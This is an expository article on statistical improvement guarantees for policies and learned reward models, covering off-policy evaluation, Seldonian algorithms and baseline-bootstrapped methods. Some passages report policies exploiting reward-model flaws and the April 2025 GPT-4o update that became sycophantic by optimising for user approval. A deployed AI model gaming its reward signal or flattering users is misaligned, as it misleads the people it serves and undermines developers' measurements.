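# High-Confidence Improvement Guarantees for Updates to Learned Reward and Value Models

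## What are policies, reward models and improvement certificates?

An improvement guarantee is a statistical statement that a new version of a decision-making system is no worse than the version it would replace, with a limit on the probability that the statement is wrong. Such guarantees exist for policies, the rules by which a system chooses what to do. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm in which the user sets a minimum level of performance and an error level δ, for example 5%. The algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum with probability at most δ. If the data don't justify a change, it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place. The guarantee attached to an approved policy is called a certificate.

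Language models add a difficulty because their developers often measure improvement with a second learned model, which they also retrain. For example, the developers of a chatbot in public use can change both the chatbot and the model that scores its answers. Users never see the scoring model, but it shapes later versions of the chatbot through training. Researchers designed certificates for changes to the chatbot, and it is not obvious how far those certificates apply to changes to the scoring model.

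### Policies and the models that score them

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that chooses an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the policy is the rule that links them. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The policy gives each possible response a probability, π(y|x), so the same prompt can get different responses.

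A reward is a number that measures how good an action was. Lambert's thermostat earns one point for each step at which the room is within two degrees of its target. The return is the total reward over a whole episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the situations that can arise and the policy's own random choices. In the usual chatbot setting, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the only reward comes at the end, so the return equals that reward.

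The baseline policy is the chatbot now in service, against which developers compare a candidate. (The word has other uses in the literature. Thomas and colleagues call their minimum performance level a baseline, and in training algorithms a baseline is a number subtracted from the reward to make the updates less noisy.)

The reward model supplies the scores. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) define it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, typically learned from human preference data. Developers keep it frozen while the chatbot trains. Lambert points out that in traditional reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the reward is a fixed part of the environment that the system's designer cannot change. But chatbot developers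 build the reward themselves and can rebuild it.

Another model, the critic, estimates how much reward the policy will still collect from a given point, such as halfway through a response. Training compares the actual reward with this estimate. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) observes that without a critic, nobody can tell whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. If the critic estimated 7, a reward of 10 is better than expected and training makes that response more likely; if it estimated 12, training makes the response less likely. In language-model training, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic estimates the expected quality of a response under the reward model, along with any penalties in the training objective. The correct estimates therefore change whenever the policy or the reward model changes. Some newer algorithms drop the critic and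 compare several responses to the same prompt instead.

"Value model" usually means the critic in the technical literature, but it can also mean a model of human values. The second meaning is closer to what a reward model is supposed to be, though only loosely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that its procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly hired labelers and the researchers themselves, and not any broader notion of human values.

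The two meanings have very different consequences for guarantees. A new critic does not change the definition of "better". A bad critic will make training go badly, but developers can still detect the problem by scoring the finished chatbot's answers with the reward model. A new reward model, however, changes the quantity that the developers test.

An evaluator is anything that scores policies or their outputs. Developers use reward models as evaluators, as well as language models prompted to act as judges, written rubrics and panels of people. The standard is the criterion an evaluator is meant to measure, such as helpfulness. An evaluator can measure its standard well or poorly, and it can change while the standard stays the same.

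### Training from human comparisons

Most chatbots' reward models come from a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They had non-experts compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and used the comparisons to train systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the games' or simulators' own reward functions. Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, with a team of 40 contractors.

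They first fine-tuned the model to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts, which gave an initial policy. The loop itself starts with labelers comparing two or more responses to the same prompt and marking which they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, about the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

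Next the developers fit scores to these choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the better-scored response wins more often, though not always:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the Ramaphosa answer 82% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each choice. The labeler chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the penalty here is 0.20. If the labeler had chosen the Zuma answer, the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have moved the two scores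 closer together.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. Liu and colleagues point out that comparison data can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own, and neither does the fact that one reward model gives higher scores than another.

With the reward model frozen, the developers then optimise the policy. The chatbot writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the average of r(x,y) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and a frozen reference copy of the old one. The divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, and the constant β sets how heavily this change is penalised. Developers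 include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference will produce responses that score well without being good.

Training continues after the policy is optimised because the reward model was trained on the old policy's responses, and the optimised policy produces different ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes reward models that became less reliable at high scores, which the researchers attributed to a lack of training data in that range. They collected new comparisons on the output of the best current policy, mixed these with the old data, trained new reward models, used those to train new policies, and repeated the process. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Responses from the later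 models were harder to judge, though. The final reward model's preferences matched people's on 74% of comparisons between responses from the early models, but on only 67% of comparisons between responses from the latest ones.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates four rounds of the loop, with a much larger "gold" reward model standing in for the human labellers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers fitted a small reward model to the labels and optimised a policy against it. The policies' gold-model scores rose, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Pooling the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than the alternatives. With every method, the policies still exploited some of the small reward model's flaws after four rounds. Developers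 of a live chatbot have no gold model, so they must rely on the reward model and on further human judgements, which are slow and costly to collect.

Refitting is also fairly common. Lambert describes leading models as products of many rounds of training, well beyond the five rounds of human-feedback training that Meta documented for Llama 2, and the scoring can change in each round.

### What a confidence bound promises

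Suppose the chatbot's developers have a candidate to replace it. They randomly draw 400 prompts that were not used in training, have both chatbots answer each one, score all the answers with the reward model, and subtract the old chatbot's score from the candidate's for each prompt. The candidate scores 0.05 higher on average, but a different 400 prompts would have given a different average, and the true average difference over all prompts might be below zero.

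A one-sided lower confidence bound allows for this. One common version, based on Student's t distribution, is

L = (sample mean) − t × s/√n,

where n is the number of prompts, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a constant that depends on δ and slightly on n. If s is 0.40 and δ is 5%, then t is about 1.65 and L = 0.05 − 1.65 × 0.02 = 0.017. The bound is above zero, and the developers approve the candidate. With only 100 prompts and the same average, L would be about −0.016, and the answer would be No Solution Found. The candidate might be just as good in both cases; the smaller sample cannot show it. The bound is one-sided because the costly mistake here is to overrate the candidate, so there is no need for an upper limit.

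The 5% means that if the developers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh prompts, the bound would exceed the true average difference in at most about 5% of the repetitions. It does not mean that this particular candidate has a 95% chance of being better. Thomas and colleagues note that calling a policy safe is a statement about belief given the observed data, not about the policy itself.

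Far more than 5% of approvals can be mistakes, even if each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a worse candidate. Suppose 1,000 candidates are each given a fresh test, and 900 are slightly worse than the chatbot in service while 100 are better. Up to 45 of the worse ones may pass. If 60 of the better ones also pass, 45 of the 105 approvals are wrong, or 43%. The share is this high because few of the candidates were better to begin with.

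The certificate also applies only to average performance, so a candidate can pass while giving worse answers to some group of users if its improvements for other users make up for the loss.

The 5% figure depends on the assumptions behind the formula. The t-based bound assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues tested three kinds of bound on artificial data with a long upper tail, using samples of 20 to 2,000 and 100,000 trials. A cautious bound that avoids the normality assumption made no errors in these trials, but it needs much more data to certify an improvement. The t-based bound erred less than 5% of the time in small samples and close to 5% in large ones. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate their spread, had an error rate near 5% at all sample sizes. On data with a different shape, the t-based and bootstrap bounds can err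 more than 5% of the time.

### When the scoring rule changes

Thomas and colleagues also require the mechanism that produces the rewards to be stationary, meaning that it stays the same between collecting the data and using the policy. This assumption matters more than the one about the shape of the data. In the chatbot test, all 400 differences came from a single reward model, A, so the certificate is that the candidate's average score under A is not lower than the old chatbot's.

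Now the developers collect new comparisons and refit, which gives reward model B. The certificate about A still holds, but nobody uses A any more, and under B the candidate might score below the chatbot it replaced. The developers could rerun the test with B, and if the candidate passes, they have a certificate about B. They would still have no assurance that moving from A to B was an improvement. Comparing the average scores from A and B would not provide it, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes their average but not how well the model fits the comparisons.

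Something like this happened with OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that an update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and several others had each looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, according to the company's account as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, when it tested new models on small groups of users. A test judged by such ratings is poorly suited to detecting that a model has learned to please the people who give them.

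A policy certificate assumes a fixed scoring rule. Whether any of its guarantee survives a change to that rule largely depends on whether the developers have a separate measure of quality by which to judge both reward models. If A and B are both meant to predict the same human judgements, fresh judgements can show which predicts better, though it takes a further argument to show that better predictions lead to a better chatbot. If the developers have instead changed their minds about what a good answer is, and now want candour where they used to reward agreeableness, then A and B differ by design, and it is unclear what "not worse" would mean.

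## How can data from an old policy certify a new one?

The chatbot developers in the earlier example could have the candidate answer 400 prompts and score the answers before any user saw them. That isn't always possible when a policy's success depends on how people respond, such as whether visitors click on an advertisement or how a patient's blood sugar changes after an insulin dose. The obvious way to measure a new policy is then to try it on people. High-confidence policy improvement instead estimates the new policy's performance from data collected under the old one.

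Researchers call this kind of estimate off-policy evaluation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as a natural gate before deployment and an easier problem than finding the best policy. To evaluate a candidate, developers only need records of what that candidate would do, whereas finding the best policy requires records of what the best policy would do.

### Reweighting the old data

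Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two advertisements. The old policy shows A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%. A log of 10,000 visits contains 160 clicks from the 8,000 people who saw A and 80 clicks from the 2,000 who saw B, so the old policy's click rate was 2.4%. A candidate policy would show A to 40% of visitors and B to 60%. The website can estimate the candidate's click rate from the log, without trying it out. B would appear three times as often as it does in the log, so each click on B counts as three. A would appear half as often, so each click on A counts as half. The weighted total is 240 + 80 = 320 clicks, which gives an estimated click rate of 3.2%.

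The multipliers 3 and 0.5 are importance weights. An importance weight is the probability that the candidate would take an action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it. Many problems involve a sequence of actions. The record of one episode, with its situations, actions and rewards, is a trajectory, and its weight is the product of the weights of all its actions:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)].

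Multiplying a trajectory's return by w gives its importance-weighted return. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, meaning that over repeated samples the estimates average to the true value.

The product can get very large. If the website showed each visitor ten advertisements in a row, a visit with ten Bs would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but the old policy would produce only about one such visit in ten million. An estimate that depends on events this rare is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the weighted returns of 500,000 trajectories from a small gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves from square to square towards a goal, and more than 357,000 fell into the lowest bar of the histogram. The average alone is therefore a poor basis for a decision,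 and the method needs a lower confidence bound.

### One candidate, one test

In the method of Thomas and colleagues, the minimum performance is usually an estimate of how well the old policy does. The algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to search for a single candidate policy. For each policy it considers, it predicts the lower bound that a test set of the planned size would give. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the minimum, it picks the one with the highest predicted performance. If none reaches it, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

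The algorithm then calculates the candidate's actual lower bound on the test set. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum, and No Solution Found otherwise.

For example, suppose the minimum is 0.58 and the candidate's weighted returns on the test set average 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 test trajectories, the t-based bound is 0.62 − 1.65 × 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.594, and the candidate passes. With 100 trajectories, the bound is about 0.537 and the candidate fails. The candidate would need about 425 trajectories to pass with the same average and spread.

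The algorithm searches for a candidate with only a fifth of the data and saves the rest for the test, because testing several candidates on the same data makes it more likely that a bad one passes. Each test can have a 5% chance of passing a bad policy, so if the algorithm tested two candidates on all the data and returned either one that passed, the chance of a mistake could be as high as 10%. With 20 bad candidates and independent mistakes, it would be 64%. A real search covers far more policies, and the one it selects often just happened to look good in that sample.

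Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, studied policies that treat everyone whose score is above some cutoff. In one simulation, the treatment was slightly harmful on average at every score, so the baseline of treating nobody was the best policy available. When they simply adopted the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, the resulting policy was worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time.

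Several candidates can be tested on the same test set if the test is stricter. Cho and colleagues use the training data to choose a handful of cutoffs, then make the test stricter for all of them jointly, using simulations that account for how strongly the estimates are correlated. This helps when the training set is small and noisy, because a method that can test only one candidate will often pick the wrong one.

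They also point out that the 2015 method treats the minimum as a fixed number, ignoring the error in estimating the old policy's performance. If the 0.58 in the example came from 1,000 returns with a standard deviation of 0.3, its standard error would be about 0.01. The old policy's true performance could then plausibly be 0.595, which is above the candidate's bound of 0.594. The remedy is to calculate a bound on the difference in performance between the two policies, as the chatbot developers did with their 400 prompts.

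### Three ways to calculate the bound

Thomas and colleagues offer three lower bounds, and only the one from a concentration inequality is exact. A concentration inequality limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, without assuming that the data have any particular shape. Theirs first clips the weighted returns X at a threshold c, so that Y = min(X, c), and then calculates

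L = (mean of Y) − s × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s is the standard deviation of the clipped returns. Clipping can only lower the average, so it can't make the bound unsafe. A low threshold throws away much of the candidate's apparent performance, while a high one makes the last term large. The algorithm picks c on a twentieth of the data and calculates the bound on the rest. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, the result is valid only if the choice of c is independent of the data that go into the bound. Returns that can be negative also need shifting first, using a known lower limit.

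This bound needs a lot of data. In the earlier example, with c = 5 and no weighted return above 5, L is about 0.534 with 1,000 trajectories, so the candidate fails. It would need about 3,000 trajectories to pass, seven times as many as with the t-based bound.

The t-based bound needs less data because it assumes normality. With importance-weighted returns, this assumption usually, though not always, makes the bound conservative, because most samples don't include the rare, very large returns and their average is therefore too low.

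The bootstrap bound avoids the assumption by resampling the data 2,000 times, with a correction for skew, but it is also only approximate. In a larger run of the test on artificial data, Thomas found that the bound's error rate was slightly above the allowed 5%.

Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "safe" when it uses the exact bound and "semi-safe" when it uses the others. In defense of the semi-safe versions, they argue that a real environment is never quite stationary, so even the exact bound gives only an approximate guarantee in practice. They add that the error from assuming normality may be small by comparison. This argument is reasonable for large samples, although the two errors can add up.

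### How the method performed

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld, on Mountain Car (a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), and on a digital marketing problem built with data from a Fortune 20 company. They set δ to 0.05 and the minimum to an estimate of the initial policy's performance.

On Mountain Car, 50 trajectories were never enough to certify a change with the exact bound. With 900, the exact bound produced an improvement, and with 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The t-based bound needed less data than the exact one, and the bootstrap needed the least.

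The researchers also found a way to make the exact bound work with less data. With little training data, the search tends to find policies that do very well on the training set and then fail the test. They therefore restricted the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. To decide how much of the new policy to allow, they used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. In an equal mixture, for example, an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time must have a probability between 20% and 70%. This reduced the data that the exact bound needed on Mountain Car from 900 trajectories to 400.

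They then ran an incremental version, which collects new trajectories with its best policy so far and keeps looking for improvements. With the bootstrap bound, it could certify improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. It wrongly declared fewer than 0.6% of policies safe on Mountain Car, and none in the other two domains. This version reuses test data in later tests, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee. The risk over many updates is a separate problem.

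These error rates are reassuring, but the experiments were not a hard test of the method. The initial policies left plenty of room for improvement, so many of the candidates were probably better, and even a lax test makes few mistakes when most candidates are good. The marketing results also come from only ten runs. Cho and colleagues ran a stricter check, a simulation in which every change was a mistake. Their own tests and adapted versions of the 2015 method all kept their error rates below the set level.

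This caution also causes good candidates to fail. In three other settings, at least half of the cutoffs that Cho and colleagues considered were better than the baseline, but an exact test using Hoeffding's inequality, which is cruder than the clipped bound, approved none of them. At δ = 0.05, the researchers' own tests passed candidates more than twice as often as the t-based version on two synthetic datasets, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling experiment. They passed more because they used a model of the outcomes to make the estimates less noisy.

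Thomas's marketing example shows how much a certificate can understate an improvement. With 100,000 trajectories, the exact method certified that a new policy had a click rate of at least 0.447%, against 0.432% for the old one. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%, so the certified gain was less than a quarter of the real one.

### How much data any method needs

Researchers have since reduced the amount of data required and can now say how far it can be reduced. In *The Certification Exponent*, Wang (2026) considers a team that wants to replace a dialogue policy using only logged conversations, and asks how many logged episodes any sound test needs.

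Each of Wang's own tests works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each logged episode. The bets make money on average if the candidate is better, and break even on average at best if it isn't. The test approves the candidate when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ, which is $1,000 for δ = 0.1%. If the candidate isn't better, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that amount.

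Any sound test needs at least ln(1/δ)/K\* episodes on average, where K\* measures how different the logged data are from the most similar data that could arise if the candidate were no better. In one simple task K\* is 0.276, so with δ = 0.1% the minimum is 6.9/0.276, or 25 episodes. Wang's main test typically needed 31. A test with the clipped bound from 2015 needed 1,024, and 9% of its runs never approved the candidate. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Wang checked the older bound only at sample sizes that double each time and divided δ among the checks. Even so, the guarantee itself doesn't seem to require most of the data that the exact 2015 bound needs in such problems.

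Some of this data requirement is unavoidable, however. In Wang's task, a policy sees a cue and has to remember it for a later decision. Each irrelevant step between the cue and the decision more than doubled the minimum number of episodes needed, and two such steps raised it from 25 to 151. If a candidate always takes one particular action at each of d steps, while the old policy chose at random among k actions, then at most one logged episode in kᵈ matches what the candidate would do. With four actions and ten steps, that is about one in a million. Wang proves that no estimator can lower the minimum, because the log doesn't contain the necessary information.

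The test can need less data if the developers also assume that actions at the intermediate steps don't affect the outcome. Long tasks then require no more data than short ones. But when Wang ran this version of the test in an environment where the assumption was false and the candidate was no better than the old policy, it approved the candidate in every run.

### What the guarantee assumes

The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the candidate would take. If the website never showed advertisement C, the log contains no data on C, and reweighting can't supply any. When returns can't be negative, this gap makes the estimate too low, so the test leans towards rejecting the candidate. Wang shows that a candidate can still pass, but only if it would beat the old policy even with the worst possible reward for every action missing from the log.

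The weights also require the old policy's action probabilities. Suppose the website's records say that it showed B to 20% of visitors when the true figure was 25%. B's weight will then be 3 instead of 2.4, and the candidate's estimated click rate will tend towards 3.75% instead of 3.2%. More data will only tighten the bound around the wrong number. If nobody recorded the probabilities, developers can estimate them. Methods such as the one Cho and colleagues use combine these estimates with a model of the outcomes, so that errors in one matter less when the other is accurate.

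The exact bound requires returns to lie within known limits, and all three bounds assume that trajectories are independent. The log must also record rewards correctly. If it counts clicks by automated programs as clicks by customers, a policy that attracts more of these programs can receive a valid certificate. The same applies when the logged reward is a reward model's score.

Finally, the environment must stay the same. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because it doesn't.

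### When the environment changes

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaced this assumption with a weaker one, that performance changes smoothly over time. Its method uses importance weights to estimate how well the candidate would have done in each past episode. It then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future.

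The method measures the forecast's uncertainty with the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the fitted curve at random and refits the curve. The old policy's future performance is also uncertain, so the method calculates a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the old policy, each with an error level of δ/2. It approves the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound.

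The researchers simulated a recommender system whose users' interests varied with the seasons, and ran it at three speeds of change with a 5% error target. A standard safety test that assumed a stationary environment led to worse policies in 20% of cases at the slowest speed, 15% at the middle speed and 12% at the fastest. The new method's rates were between 4.7% and 6.6%, slightly above the target at the higher speeds. This isn't surprising, because its guarantee holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and the method reuses test data. With no safety test, the rates were around 40%.

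Surprisingly, the standard test did worst when the environment changed slowly. According to the researchers, fast change makes the returns noisier, which lowers the bound, so the test rejects more candidates. When change is slow, the old data look consistent, and the test approves candidates based on outdated evidence.

The rewards changed in this simulation, so the method covers some changes to how a policy is scored. It does not cover sudden jumps, and it assumes that the policy's past actions do not influence the change. Replacing a chatbot's reward model is likely to break both conditions, because the scores change all at once and developers often fit the new reward model to comparisons of the chatbot's own responses.

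### Guarantees for other kinds of behaviour

The procedure isn't restricted to average reward. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned it into a general way of designing machine learning algorithms, which they named the Seldonian framework after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy constraints of the form

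Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the algorithm's output, such as a policy. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which g is the minimum acceptable performance minus the policy's performance.

The designer of such an algorithm first writes down a goal and a set of constraints, then decides which definitions of undesirable behaviour users may choose and how they can express them, and finally builds the algorithm to meet the constraints for any permitted choice. This is meant to move the burden of preventing undesirable behaviour from the user to the designer. A doctor, for example, may be able to recognise a bad outcome without knowing how likely it is under each treatment or how heavily to penalise it in an objective function.

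In one of the paper's examples, algorithms predict the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. A user of the Seldonian algorithm could require the average errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points, and the algorithm met this requirement with a probability of about 95%.

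In another example, algorithms adjust the insulin doses of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such doses in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. The comparison suggests that a penalty in the reward is a poor substitute for a separate constraint, at least when data are scarce.

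The framework covers only harms that somebody has thought to define. It also treats No Solution Found as safe, which is sensible when the old policy is acceptable but much less so when that policy is doing harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split, search and safety test to language models, and makes the same assumption about No Solution Found.

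### Changing only part of the policy

A result of No Solution Found rejects the whole candidate, even if it is clearly better for most people and doubtful only for the rest. The doubtful cases add noise that can make it fail. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the new policy abstain in those cases and leave the decision to the baseline.

Their algorithm works with policies that either give or withhold a treatment. It uses half of the training data to find the policy with the best estimated results, along with all the policies that do nearly as well. For each of these other policies, it creates a version that abstains whenever that policy and the best one disagree about a person, because the data don't clearly show which is right. It then uses the other half of the training data to choose among these versions. To encourage abstention, the algorithm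 credits each abstention with slightly more than the expected result of deciding the treatment by coin toss, and the size of this bonus controls how often the policy abstains. Finally, the algorithm replaces every abstention with the baseline's decision, which gives a complete policy to test.

The researchers didn't know the right bonus in advance, so they tried five values, from 0 to 0.20, and tested the resulting policies in turn on held-out data. To allow for the five tests, they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of tests. Each policy therefore had to pass at the 1% level, which kept the total chance of a mistake at 5% or less. The algorithm returns the first policy that passes.

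The bound behind these tests is a normal approximation, so the error rate needs to be checked directly. Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the algorithm returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more observations, it also found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 method, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than a simpler approach that picks the policy with the best estimated results and tests it once. So far the method covers only a choice between two actions, and running it efficiently on common types of policy, such as decision trees, remains an open problem.

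## How do methods that stay close to the baseline get their guarantees?

Thomas and colleagues let their algorithm search freely for a candidate because a separate test decides whether to accept it. Other methods get their guarantees by restricting how the candidate can differ from the baseline. They limit the size of the change or allow changes only where the data support them.

### Taking small steps

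One way to improve a policy is to estimate the value of every action in every state and then always take the action with the highest estimate. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this greedy update is risky. If the value estimates for the old policy are off by at most ε, the greedy policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.02 could lower performance by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

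Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, follows the greedy policy π′ only a small part of the time:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s).

With α = 0.01, the new policy makes one decision in a hundred as π′ would, and the rest as before.

The step has to be small because of where the measurements come from. Developers can measure how good the choices of π′ are in the states that the old policy visits. Kakade and Langford call this average the policy advantage, 𝔸. It is the expected gain from letting π′ choose one action and then returning to the old policy. If π′ took over completely, it might reach states that the old policy rarely visited, where its choices could be bad. With a small step, the system keeps visiting mostly the same states, and the measured advantage remains a good guide. The theorem is

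η(π_new) − η(π) ≥ [α/(1 − γ)] × [𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

Here η is performance, and ε is the largest average gain or loss in any state from letting π′ choose one action. For small steps, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so if the advantage is positive, a small enough step is guaranteed to improve performance.

However, the guaranteed gains are too small to be useful. Developers rarely know ε, so Kakade and Langford replace it with the largest possible reward, R. The best step is then (1 − γ)𝔸/4R, which guarantees an improvement of 𝔸²/8R. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and 𝔸 is 0.1, the new policy would follow π′ on one decision in 400, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. To guarantee a total gain of 0.1, developers would need 80 such updates, each with a new measurement of the advantage, and the advantage usually shrinks as the policy improves.

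Most of this weakness comes from not knowing ε. If the developers knew ε was no larger than 0.1, the theorem would allow a step of about 4.6% and guarantee a gain of 0.019, about 15 times as much. But they would have to check every state to know this, including states the old policy never visits. Kakade and Langford add that a two-state environment can meet the bound exactly at every step size, so nobody can tighten the formula without more information about the environment.

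The method also requires developers to restart the system in states drawn from a distribution they choose, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital. The guarantee covers average performance from those restart states, which may differ from the states in which real episodes begin. The final policy is also awkward to use because it is a random mixture of all the greedy policies found along the way, as *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) describes.

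Small steps remain standard practice, but without the guarantee. According to *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), the practical algorithm TRPO (trust region policy optimization) comes from a general improvement bound of this kind through a series of approximations. Ouyang and colleagues trained their chatbot with a closely related algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theory behind both algorithms requires accurate values for essentially every state-action pair, which the learned critics used in practice do not supply. The Kullback–Leibler penalty in chatbot training serves the same purpose as a small α, but it provides no guarantee because developers don't derive its weight from a loss they are willing to accept.

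Eshwar and colleagues restore part of the guarantee by changing how the critic is trained. Their algorithm accepts a new critic only if each of its estimates is at least as high as the previous critic's and no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. If a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, its true value is 10. An estimate of 8 meets the second condition because it is below 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, while an estimate of 12 fails because it is above 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. The estimates therefore give a lower bound on the policy's true performance that never falls from one update to the next.

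This is a guarantee for updates to a value model, but it requires a fixed reward. If the developers cut the reward to 0.5 per step, the true value drops to 5, and the old estimate of 8 is no longer a lower bound. The proof also requires exact knowledge of how the environment responds to each action. In simulated robot tasks without this knowledge, the critics' estimates mostly rose and were often, but not always, below the returns the policies achieved.

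### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Conservative policy iteration takes the same small step everywhere. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decide separately for each state-action pair whether the data justify a change. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the log in each state, and compares this count N(x,a) with a threshold:

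π_new(a|x) = π₀(a|x) whenever N(x,a) < N_min.

The new policy copies the baseline's probability for any action with too few observations. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

For example, a customer-support chatbot might have two states. When a new request arrives, the chatbot can answer at once or ask a clarifying question. After the customer has clarified, it can answer or hand the case to a human agent. The log contains 200 conversations, and the threshold is 20.

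| State | Action | Baseline | Times in log | Solved | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New request | Answer at once | 75% | 150 | 60% | 0% |
| New request | Ask a question | 25% | 50 | 82% | 100% |
| Clarified request | Answer | 90% | 45 | 80% | 90% |
| Clarified request | Hand to a human | 10% | 5 | 100% | 10% |

Only five cases went to a human agent, so the new policy keeps that action at 10%. For new requests, both counts are above 20, and asking a question leads to a solution more often, so the new policy always asks. Its estimated success rate is 82%, compared with 65.5% for the baseline.

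An unrestricted method would always ask and then always hand the case over, because human agents solved all five such cases in the log. But if they really solve only 60% of such cases, they would still have an 8% chance of solving five out of five. The unrestricted policy would then solve 60% of requests, less than the baseline's 64.5%, while SPIBB's policy would solve 78%, assuming the other rates in the log are accurate.

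The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N_min) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)] − estimated gain.

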